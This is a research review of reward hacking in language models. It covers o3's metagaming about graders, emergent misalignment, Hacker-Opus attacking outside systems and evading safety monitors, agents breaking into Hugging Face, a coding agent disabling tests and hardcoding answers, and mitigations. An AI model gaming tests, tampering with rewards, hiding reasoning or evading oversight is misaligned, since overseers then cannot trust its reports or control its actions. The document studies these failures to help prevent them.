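The documents never mentioned test files, so an isolated habit of editing test files would not explain why the models followed the grader's style more closely. The difference between the two models also matches Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had picked up reward-seeking faster and talked about it more openly. On Broken Promises, though, the cheating version of Kimi often favoured the grader less than the original did. The estimates for that test were very uncertain, partly because Kimi almost never wrote in one of the styles being measured. A separate Anthropic experiment suggests that the setting matters too. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Hacker-Opus, a model Anthropic deliberately trained badly, misbehaved on ethical questions mainly when they resembled graded tasks.

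None of this shows that reward is these models' only goal. A commenter replying to Turner in the discussion of *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* doubts that o3 would take over its own reward circuit if it could. The commenter thinks that o3 wants to solve the task in certain coding contexts and that this may not extend much further, but still expects reinforcement to make capable models at least partly fitness-seeking. The contrastive study supports this middle position better than either extreme. It shows that beliefs about the grader influence behaviour, but it cannot show whether the model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

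### A failed replication

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports a replication attempt from ARENA, a training course in AI safety research. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. In broadly the same design, different checkpoints learned from synthetic documents what the grader liked and what another party liked. vigji compared whose preference each checkpoint followed and did not find the increase in reward-seeking.

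This result comes from one course project and one family of models, so it can't overturn the o3 finding. But the o3 finding also comes from one training run, and outsiders can't rerun it without OpenAI's checkpoints. vigji published the code, documents, fine-tuned adapters and test outputs, so others can check the null result.

The two results may differ because Olmo's reinforcement was too short or too uniform to make reasoning about graders useful, or because Olmo is less able to reason about them. Olmo's starting point may also matter, since it is trained by imitation and then on preferences before RLVR. The comparison doesn't show which, if any, of these explanations is correct.

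The method could also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before the measurements became reliable. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the procedure failed. A model can correctly answer direct questions about an implanted fact and still not use it when writing code. The parties in the documents also have to be relevant to the model, and OpenAI's leadership, for example, has no obvious authority over Kimi or Olmo.

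RLVR does seem to make Olmo talk more about being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* found that Olmo-3.1-32B-Think mentioned being evaluated about twice as often as Olmo-3-32B-Think, which had about three weeks less RLVR but otherwise the same training data. It also found that imitation increased such remarks, preference training then sharply reduced them, and RLVR raised them again. A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour to please the grader, so this finding does not contradict vigji's.

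### Guessing how the score works

Researchers can also look for reward-seeking in a model's chain of thought. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examined the same part of o3's training and found that the model reasoned more and more about scoring and oversight. The paper calls this *metagaming*, after the practice in tabletop games of using knowledge from outside the story to choose a character's move.

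In tests of alignment, the share of attempts in which the model remarked that its alignment was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Such remarks stayed at zero in tests of ability, but the broader category of metagaming increased in both. Metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning did not explain the increase.

The model often guessed at how it was being judged. In one test, it wondered whether a hidden evaluation would compare two sets of answers. In another, it speculated that the score depended on certain keywords, and called the same situation both an evaluation and training. It used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it, and "Redwood" for almost anything connected with AI safety or testing. A model can also recognise a safety test correctly and still wrongly conclude that following dangerous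 instructions will earn it reward.

An increase in this reasoning did not reliably come with worse behaviour. In a test where the model could give a safety board false answers about its wish for power, metagaming increased but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. OpenAI also found that successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments over this period, so a model can start reasoning about its grader without cheating often.

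A model may also be considering the grader without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where the model wrote nothing about grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that it had been using the representation.

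### What about finished models?

The o3 checkpoints were never released as products, and o3 had further training before release, including safety training. OpenAI compared the late checkpoint with the released model on three tests. In the first, the model had to fix software that could not be fixed. In the second, it had a reason to hide its abilities, and in the third, it had an incentive to falsify records.

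| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Hiding abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The third row could mean that safety training gave the model better reasons for behaving well, or that the model learned not to write about the grader. OpenAI cannot yet tell which. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher involved in this work calls the tendency "definitely not completely undone" by safety training, but leaves open how much of the tendency was removed and how much was only hidden.

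The measured rate of metagaming is much lower in ordinary use than in these tests. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of sampled internal conversations with Codex and about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT replies. The model did not recognise that it was in real use in any of the confirmed cases. These figures count only reasoning that a monitor flagged and people then confirmed.

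The contrastive study includes two finished models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, which were already public before Redwood trained them to cheat. Before that training, they followed the grader's coding style by 33 and 2 points respectively. This suggests that released models can be sensitive to graders, to widely varying degrees. But each figure is a single measurement, so any bias in the documents could distort it. The figures also come from a harmless choice of style, so they don't show that either model would break a promise to please a grader.

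Rates of cheating in current products do not show whether models care about the grader either. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the testing company Gray Swan found reward hacking in 0.8 per cent of cases for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But a reward-seeker may avoid cheating because it expects graders to catch it, and a model with a fixed habit of editing tests may cheat without considering the grader. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, even when the user wanted something else. This is one user's judgement, but it is compatible with Gray Swan's low figure for Astra, because a model can try to please a grader without breaking any rules.

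## Does learning to cheat on tasks change how a model behaves elsewhere?

A model that earns reward by editing test files may learn only that trick, or it may learn to look for flaws in other graders. It may also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to grading, such as lying to users or sabotaging their work. Researchers have looked for all of these effects, and their results conflict.

### From insecure code to general malice

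An experiment that used no reward suggests that training a model to behave badly on one task can make it behave badly elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate a programmer who gives users code with security holes and doesn't tell them. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It told a bored user to try expired medicines, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind. *Nature* published the work in January 2026.

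The effect depended on what the code implied about its author. When the training examples showed a user asking for insecure code for a cybersecurity class, the model learned to write it without becoming malicious in general. Some of the same researchers later trained a model to call birds by their 19th-century names, and its answers began to include 19th-century opinions about a woman's place in the home. In both cases, the model seems to have generalized from one detail to a whole character.

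*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduced emergent misalignment in three model families and in a model with only half a billion parameters. With better training data, small models gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time, up from 6 per cent in earlier work, and 99 per cent of their answers were coherent. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the effect. It also finds that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. This may be because a model that gives bad advice only about medicine must also learn not to give it on other subjects.

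All of these experiments trained models by imitation, and a model might draw a quite different lesson from reward.

### When the lesson comes from a reward

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested this by training reasoning models with one of two graders, both language models following written instructions. One grader rewarded accurate answers and the other rewarded inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers on a narrow topic produced broad misalignment, and this held in many subject areas. Since a score carries so little information, the paper takes this result to suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

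Selfishness learned in one task can also spread to other behaviour. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its points in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or betray each other. The model played against a cooperative opponent and learned to betray it. In a common version of the game, betraying a cooperator earns 5 points and cooperating with one earns 3, so over ten rounds against someone who always cooperates, constant betrayal earns 50 points and constant cooperation earns 30. Against an opponent who copies the other player's last move, constant betrayal would earn only 14, because after the first round both players would betray each other and earn 1 point a round.

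After training, the model was consistently more selfish on three tests: a game in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say, a measure of how much weight it gave to other people's gains, and a narcissism questionnaire. The money game is similar to the training task, since exploiting someone who cannot retaliate earns more in both. The questionnaire is less similar, but it measures only how the model describes itself. The model did not cheat in training, because the rules allowed betrayal and the reward was for points. The result shows that a narrow reward can change social behaviour more widely, even when the model has not found a flaw in the grader.

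In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. Early tasks rewarded flattering users about their politics, and later ones rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then put the model in a new setting where it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14 per cent, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never edited the code in 100,000 attempts. The cheating carried over to a new setting, but rarely, and only as another form of reward gaming.

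In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved much more broadly. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents. They then used reinforcement on programming environments from Anthropic's own training, where those methods worked. Besides cheating, the model pretended to share its developers' values, cooperated with malicious users and, in about 12 per cent of attempts at one task, tried to sabotage research meant to detect cheating.

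Three countermeasures worked. The most direct was to prevent the model from cheating. Another was to make safety training more varied, since training on ordinary chat prompts alone had improved behaviour in chat but left misalignment in tasks where the model acted as an agent. The third was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is allowed.

### Repeating the experiment on open models

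Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun that experiment, because the model and the programming environments are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) describes an open version built by the UK AI Security Institute. It used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss. The training tasks were competition programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them. Each environment had three flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem.

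In one setting, the prompt described the flaws and asked the model not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 invented documents about such cheating, and the prompt didn't mention it. The researchers used a variant of GRPO for reinforcement, then tested the models on general questions in the style of Betley and colleagues, questions about AI alignment, and two scenarios that tempt the model to disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear bad intent, to exclude confused or garbled answers from small models.

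| Model and source of knowledge about cheating | General questions | Alignment questions | Disrupts monitor | Frames colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
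| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

(The runs with prompts had no KL penalty, and neither did those with documents.)

Nearly all the misbehaviour is in the last two columns. In two runs that differed only in their random seed, the model framed the colleague 65 and 39 per cent of the time, so any single figure is a rough guide. The prompted rows also show some of the most misaligned runs, and the table leaves out gpt-oss-120b, which hardly changed.

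To check whether cheating was responsible, Golechha and colleagues repeated the reinforcement with the flaws removed. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned after training with the flaws than without them. The comparison was less clear for Olmo 7B, because its behaviour got slightly worse even without the flaws. The invented documents also raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and gpt-oss-120b before reinforcement began, which had not happened in Anthropic's experiment. The two gpt-oss models never learned to cheat from the documents alone.

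The researchers dropped two of the study's original six tests as unsuitable for these models, but the formula for the overall score apparently still counts them as zeros. For Olmo 7B's first run with documents, the overall score is 12.8 per cent, which equals the sum of the four remaining results divided by six. The average of the four results in the table is 19 per cent. Most of either figure comes from one scenario.

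Unexpectedly, models trained with a KL penalty often wrote a chain of thought that appeared to solve the problem honestly, then cheated anyway. Golechha and colleagues saw less misalignment in such cases and suspect that a model that cheats without reasoning about it has only memorised the trick. The evidence is thin, because they compared only a couple of runs that differed in the penalty. Olmo 7B's overall score in the prompted setting was 4.0 per cent without a penalty and 4.3 per cent with the larger penalty. A model that hides its reasoning may also be harder to catch in tests that rely on its chain of thought.

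### Cheating that stayed close to cheating

A team in the MATS research fellowship, an AI safety training programme, trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b without either the documents or the hints. It used reinforcement learning on a large and varied set of programming tasks with flaws that the models had to find for themselves. Many of the flaws had to be exploited in different ways, so one memorised trick could not work on every task. Both models learned to cheat often. In most of the attempts where gpt-oss cheated, it first thought about how to solve the problem and then wrote something like "but we can cheat".

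The models also cheated on some tasks they had never seen, including one in which a model could obtain more processors than it was allowed. Learning to cheat did not change their character, however. On the six tests from Anthropic's 2025 study, both models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, as it had before training. Long conversations with the models also revealed nothing worrying.

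Even the cheating spread less than the team had expected. In a new environment, the models tended to try the first exploit they came up with and then stop. In a maze task, for instance, the reward was easy to game, but the models rarely looked at the file that calculated it. When they did, they exploited it. The team concluded that training had given the models a set of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, rather than a general drive for reward. It also acknowledged that the training may have been too short or badly tuned, since Kimi was hard to train and gpt-oss began to produce random tokens near the end of its run.

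*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, likewise found transfer from one kind of cheating to another. It used four "vulnerability games". As IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* explains, the models could score well by:

- behaving safely only when a request was written in the style of a test;
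- claiming that their answers were right when nobody was likely to check;
- writing summaries that shared many words with the reference text, whatever their quality;
- changing a score field instead of solving the task.

The second game shows how easily a reward can favour dishonesty. Suppose that claiming to be right earns 1 point, that an audit which exposes a false claim costs 3 points, and that admitting an error earns nothing. If the grader audits a share *a* of the answers, a false claim earns on average (1 − a) − 3a, or 1 − 4a. Lying therefore pays whenever audits are rarer than one in four. (The numbers are invented.)

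Models often found the loopholes without being told to cheat, and their ordinary scores sometimes stayed the same or improved meanwhile. Learning one exploit could make a model better at another or quicker to learn a new one. Other models learned the habits by imitating a cheating model's answers, but in several cases a habit was harder to remove if the model had learned it by reinforcement. IBM Research describes the exploits as broadly generalisable skills. The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, calling the transfer "structured but limited". Both descriptions are of transfer from one kind of cheating to another, which is very different from the malice that Betley and colleagues saw.

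Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up falls between the two. Richard Qi and colleagues took a model the size of Claude Opus and trained it with large-scale reinforcement on 80 production environments where they knew cheating was possible. They think the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, plausibly shows what normal training could produce if the company made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

Hacker-Opus did far worse things than edit tests. In simulated cybersecurity exercises, it left its test environment and attacked outside systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. The checkpoint its training started from never carried out an unauthorised attack in these exercises. Hacker-Opus was also willing to tamper with its own reward, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so it could cheat.

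Without a clear grader, however, Hacker-Opus appeared aligned. According to Astral Codex Ten, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet when invited, but it could be made to do such things if the prompt said it would be graded and the grader was obvious in the environment. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current episode. They also warn that ordinary alignment tests would have revealed almost nothing wrong with it.

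### What does cheating say about the cheater?

Golechha and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why Anthropic's 2025 model became broadly malicious when these later models did not. They suggest that emergent misalignment happens when a model moves from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". To make that move, the model must regard cheating as bad and itself as the one cheating. Many open models have a weak sense of who they are, and some can't name themselves, so they may be less likely to make it. If so, training a model to have a firm, consistent character could make misalignment spread further once it has started.

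The original experiment supports this account, because giving an innocent reason for the same code, a cybersecurity class, prevented the spread. Anthropic's results with inoculation prompting also support it. In the open version of the experiment, however, runs with such prompts had the highest rates of disrupting the monitor and framing the colleague, although those runs used a KL penalty and the differences were not clear-cut.

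The MATS team tried the opposite. Partway through training, it began telling the model that cheating was a sign of a broken, misaligned system and was completely unacceptable. According to the theory, a model that kept cheating under that instruction should have concluded that it was misaligned. Cheating dipped and then recovered, but the tests still showed no misalignment. This result counts against the theory, but less strongly because the models never mentioned the instruction in their reasoning and may have learned to ignore it.

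A lack of the right "personality" can't be the whole reason either. Kimi and gpt-oss both became broadly misaligned when the team trained them to imitate insecure code, so both are capable of emergent misalignment even though reinforcement didn't produce it.

A newer model that starts to cheat may not take after a criminal, because the internet now contains many accounts of coding agents that game their tests but are otherwise helpful, and the model could take after those instead. One researcher who discussed the MATS result proposed this explanation for Kimi, though it is less likely for gpt-oss. It would be hard to test without control over what a model reads in pretraining. OpenAI's study of metagaming in o3 is consistent with this explanation, since the late checkpoint's reasoning never resembled the villainous character seen in emergent misalignment, even when the model took misaligned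 actions. But o3's training included so little successful reward hacking that the study is weak evidence about what a lot of it would do.

The invented documents may also have mattered. Training on thousands of pages about reward hacking could lead a model to group a handful of programming tricks into a single concept with a bad reputation, so that learning the tricks would also mean learning to do something regarded as bad. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute used such documents, and the MATS team did not. But the first two groups also found some misalignment when they described the tricks only in the prompt, so the documents are not essential. A description in the prompt may have a similar effect by presenting the tricks as forbidden.

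### Does earlier safety training hold?

The models had also been trained differently before the experiments. Anthropic's 2025 experiment began with a pretrained model, and the Olmo models in the open replication had at most been trained to imitate examples. Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b were finished products whose developers had already trained them to behave well. Broadly, the models with the least safety training became the most misaligned.

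*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has the best evidence that this is more than a coincidence. In its experiments, when models were rewarded for inaccurate answers, those trained only to be helpful became substantially more misaligned than those that had also had safety training. Training by imitation had not shown the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that the starting model's behaviour matters more in reinforcement than in imitation. A well-behaved model seldom writes a malicious answer for reward to strengthen, whereas imitation gives it malicious answers to copy. That would explain how GPT-4o, Kimi and gpt-oss could go wrong despite their safety training.

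The explanation doesn't fit every result. The smaller gpt-oss model had received OpenAI's safety training but still disrupted the monitor in 18 per cent of tests after learning to cheat. Models from different developers also differ in size, pretraining data and much else. A fairer comparison would give copies of one model different amounts of safety training and then train them on the same flawed tasks, as the accuracy experiment did with its graders.

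Some of the apparent disagreement could come from what researchers choose to publish. A participant in the discussion of the MATS result said that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment through reward hacking had failed, some before Anthropic's 2025 paper, and that nobody had written them up. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

### A visible grader

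Hacker-Opus suggests that a model can do whatever scores well when someone is scoring it and still behave as before elsewhere. This is close to the reward-seeking that Apollo Research and OpenAI measured in o3, whose honesty came to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded.

In the open replication, telling a misaligned Olmo 32B that it was being evaluated improved its behaviour more than telling it to act ethically. This result and the seemingly opposite one from Hacker-Opus could both come from models adapting to how their behaviour is likely to be scored. An announced evaluation may suggest that good behaviour will score well, while the tasks given to Hacker-Opus made it clear that bad behaviour would. Golechha and colleagues tested only two models on this point and don't put much weight on the result.

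If a model misbehaves only on tasks it classifies as graded, how often it misbehaves elsewhere depends on how well it can tell the two apart. Suppose it cheats on 60 per cent of the tasks it classifies as graded, and mistakes one ordinary task in a thousand for a graded one. It will then cheat on 600 of every million ordinary tasks. Many real jobs also look like graded tasks. One programmer describes telling a coding agent to keep working until a few hundred tests passed, and finding hours later that it had disabled 15 of them as impossible and written the expected answers into the program for 10 others. Nobody was training the agent, but its stated goal was to pass tests.

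Task length and lack of supervision might explain that example better than the grader does. Graded tasks tend to be long, and the agent works through them alone, whereas most everyday use involves short exchanges with a person who can object. Adding a grader to an ethical question changed Hacker-Opus's answer, which is evidence that the grader matters, but length and lack of supervision may also contribute.

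Models can treat real systems as part of an exercise. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it available. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When investigators showed separate copies of the model the same output without the preceding history, the copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real.

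The investigators then reran the episode from various points with clearer signs that the target was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness. For the theory of confinement, this means a model can keep treating a situation as an exercise because that belief lets it finish the task. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

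### Reflexes and goal-seeking

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist arrived at a similar theory from everyday use. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had a reputation for cheating on benchmarks, but he saw hardly any cheating in his own programming work. He did see plenty of annoying habits, such as a dramatic style that the model keeps up however often the user objects. He therefore distinguishes *reflexes*, which a model produces in much the same way whatever the circumstances, from *goal-seeking*, in which it adjusts a multi-step plan as it learns what works. As Astral Codex Ten summarises his theory, reflexes spread from training into ordinary use, while goal-seeking stays confined to tasks that resemble those graded in training.

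The distinction is useful because researchers can test it by changing the evidence. A model that flatters in order to please should stop when the user says they don't want flattery. If it agrees, apologises and flatters again, the flattery is a reflex. Breaking into a computer system can't be a reflex, because the model has to change its approach after each failed attempt.

Hacker-Opus fits the theory well, since it pursued long plans only when a grader was present. The MATS models' habit of trying one familiar trick and giving up looks like a reflex, so under the theory it should have spread widely, but it transferred unevenly even among graded programming tasks. Reflexes may depend on a familiar setting too. Reflexes and planning may also become harder to tell apart as training gets more varied, because a large enough collection of reflexes, each triggered by a different cue, could look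 like flexible planning.

Nostalgebraist himself stresses that the theory doesn't explain why cheating fails to carry over to ordinary use. Programming skill from reinforcement clearly does carry over, or developers would not pay for it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and the lead author of the PPO algorithm, offered an explanation in a comment. As Astral Codex Ten understands him, some training tasks have automatic graders that a model can defeat outright, while others have graders that apply looser criteria and that a model can at most sway. On this view, models correctly treat a human user as more like the second kind of grader. Their good behaviour with users is then also a product of reinforcement, and their misbehaviour should be subtle, such as overselling a result instead of tampering with a score.

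The two accounts differ over what happens when a looser grader is present. Nostalgebraist's division would predict elaborate scheming wherever a model sees a score to be won, while Schulman's would predict it only for scores that a model can take by force. No controlled experiment has tested either account. Critics of nostalgebraist also doubt the observation behind the puzzle, because other heavy users report that models cheat fairly regularly in everyday programming, especially on long and difficult jobs.

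### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 700 took part. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

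That motive resembles what Hacker-Opus did, and Anthropic tested the resemblance with simulations based on this incident and another reported by the UK AI Security Institute. Hacker-Opus took part in unauthorised attacks in every simulation, while the checkpoint from before its training took part in none. Anthropic tentatively concludes that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for the recent incidents. The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that such training can produce this behaviour in one model, but it can't establish what caused the behaviour in OpenAI's agents, which were trained separately.

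When Anthropic searched for the cause of its own incidents, it found biased reasoning in records of reinforcement, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests that the tasks were not directly rewarding it. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true.

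## What helps reinforcement teach the intended lesson?

Developers can add training environments that teach good behaviour, as Anthropic did. They can also act earlier, by fixing the tasks or changing the tendencies the model starts with, or they can change how training updates the model. Most of these remedies depend on someone noticing the unwanted behaviour and finding a way to measure it.

### Repairing the tasks

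Training cannot reinforce cheating if cheating never earns reward. Preventing cheating worked in Anthropic's 2025 experiment, but finding every flaw that allows it is hard. The online essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* mentions a proposal to let models report tasks that reward cheating. As with the reward for stopping, a reward for reporting that is too small would favour the exploit, while one that is too large would favour reporting sound tasks.

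A developer who repairs most of the tasks still leaves some cheating among mostly honest work, and that mixture can hide the damage. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to imitate a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. The rate was 22.3 per cent when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training examples. Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code worked much better, but the Python format still raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41 per cent.

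These models learned by imitation, so we can't infer from the figures how much harm a few leftover flaws would do in reinforcement. But the figures show that a clean result on standard tests is weak evidence that the repairs caught everything.

### Influencing which motives a model tries out

The essay on motivation-space suggests that developers might be able to influence why a model does something without reducing the reward it earns, because reward can't separate motives that lead to the same actions. For example, one model might exploit a faulty test while reasoning that the environment is confusing and it is trying to help. Another might reason that it has found an exploit. Both get full marks, but they may carry different lessons into other situations. Because the first motive doesn't reduce reward, training puts little pressure on the model to lose it.

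The suggested techniques include framing the task in the prompt, discarding attempts with unwanted reasoning, and doing extra pretraining on documents, as in the experiment with stories about a cheating Claude. The essay calls the evidence suggestive, since no experiment has separated the effect of motives from that of actions.

Discarding bad attempts may also fail, as it did when GPT-4o-mini learned to cheat after being trained on honest solutions. A model could learn to describe its motives favourably while something else drives its behaviour, much as people rationalise. A capable model might steer its own training by writing high-scoring attempts that express particular motives, so that training preserves them.

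### Subtracting a penalty for a trait

During training, a developer can make an unwanted trait less profitable, as Soubki and colleagues suggested. If r is the ordinary reward and s the trait score, the new reward is

r − λs

where λ sets the price of the trait. Suppose each answer's probability grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. The selection term in the Price equation is then proportional to

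Cov(r − λs, s) = Cov(r, s) − λ Var(s)

This is zero when λ = Cov(r, s) / Var(s). In the earlier example, three of the four correct answers and one of the four wrong ones flattered the user, so the covariance is 0.125 and the variance is 0.25. A penalty of 0.5 therefore keeps flattery from becoming more common in the first update, and a larger penalty makes it less common.

In practice the developer has only a detector's estimate of s. If the detector flags 90 per cent of flattering answers and 10 per cent of plain ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the answer is correct, the penalty is only 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as effective as one based on the true s. Raising λ to 0.625 compensates for this.

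Mistakes that follow a pattern are much worse. Suppose one of the three flattering correct answers is subtle and the detector always misses it. With λ at 0.5, long training has the following result.

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | Reward after penalty | Share approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, openly flattering | 25% | 0.5 | 0% |
| Correct, subtly flattering | 12.5% | 1 | 50% |
| Correct, plain | 12.5% | 1 | 50% |
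| Wrong, openly flattering | 12.5% | −0.5 | 0% |
| Wrong, plain | 37.5% | 0 | 0% |

The detector's reading falls from 37.5 per cent to zero, but half the answers flatter the user both at the start and at the end. Raising λ has no effect because the penalty never applies to the subtly flattering answer.

The penalised reward is also a proxy, so a policy can over-optimise it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* gives a similar warning about confining a model's internal activity to a safe range. If reinforcement pushes hard against the limit, training will eventually find a way around it that goes undetected. The essay recommends recording how often and how strongly the limit is applied. A developer who uses a detector in the reward also needs a different one outside it, because the first is no longer an independent check.

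### Keeping updates in trusted directions

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents another approach, which needs no detector and restricts the directions in which training can move the parameters. The change in one layer's parameters since training began forms a matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits that matrix into simpler changes ranked by size, each with its own direction.

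The researchers compared the largest direction at step 20 with the one at step 80 in each of two runs. On a scale where 1 means no change in direction, the similarity was about 0.8 in the run without reward hacking and about 0.2 lower in the run with it. In some layers of the second run, it fell below 0.1.

Their method first trains the model briefly by imitation on clean data and keeps the K largest directions of change. During reinforcement, it replaces each layer's gradient G with

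G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The columns of U are the trusted directions, and Λ gives more weight to those that mattered more in the clean training. For instance, if the only trusted direction is along the first axis, a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0).

Deng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using math problems whose prompts contained a loophole. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole.

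| Training | Peak true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Two competing methods for stabilising training also ended at zero. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a model nearly as good, but finding that peak requires a test without the loophole.

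The method delays hacking but may not prevent it. With one direction, the model's hacking stayed below the ordinary run's level for 400 steps, but with five or ten directions it reached that level at about step 200. If the stated batch size counts answers, two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the last column ends at about that point. Some of the delay could come from slower learning, because the method discards part of every gradient. A run with a lower learning rate would test that. The method also requires clean examples, and it would miss a shortcut that uses the same directions as honest work. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary.

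### Telling the model that misbehaviour is allowed

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions and leaves the reward and the gradient alone. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) published it in October 2025, in separate papers called *Inoculation Prompting*. To keep a model from learning to cheat on tests, for example, a developer adds the instruction "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to every training prompt and removes it after training.

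Tan and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English but still often used capitals.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This fits how imitation training works, where each update raises the score of the target token in proportion to 1 − p, and p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the model would begin an answer in Spanish 1 per cent of the time without the instruction and 95 per cent of the time with it, 1 − p falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

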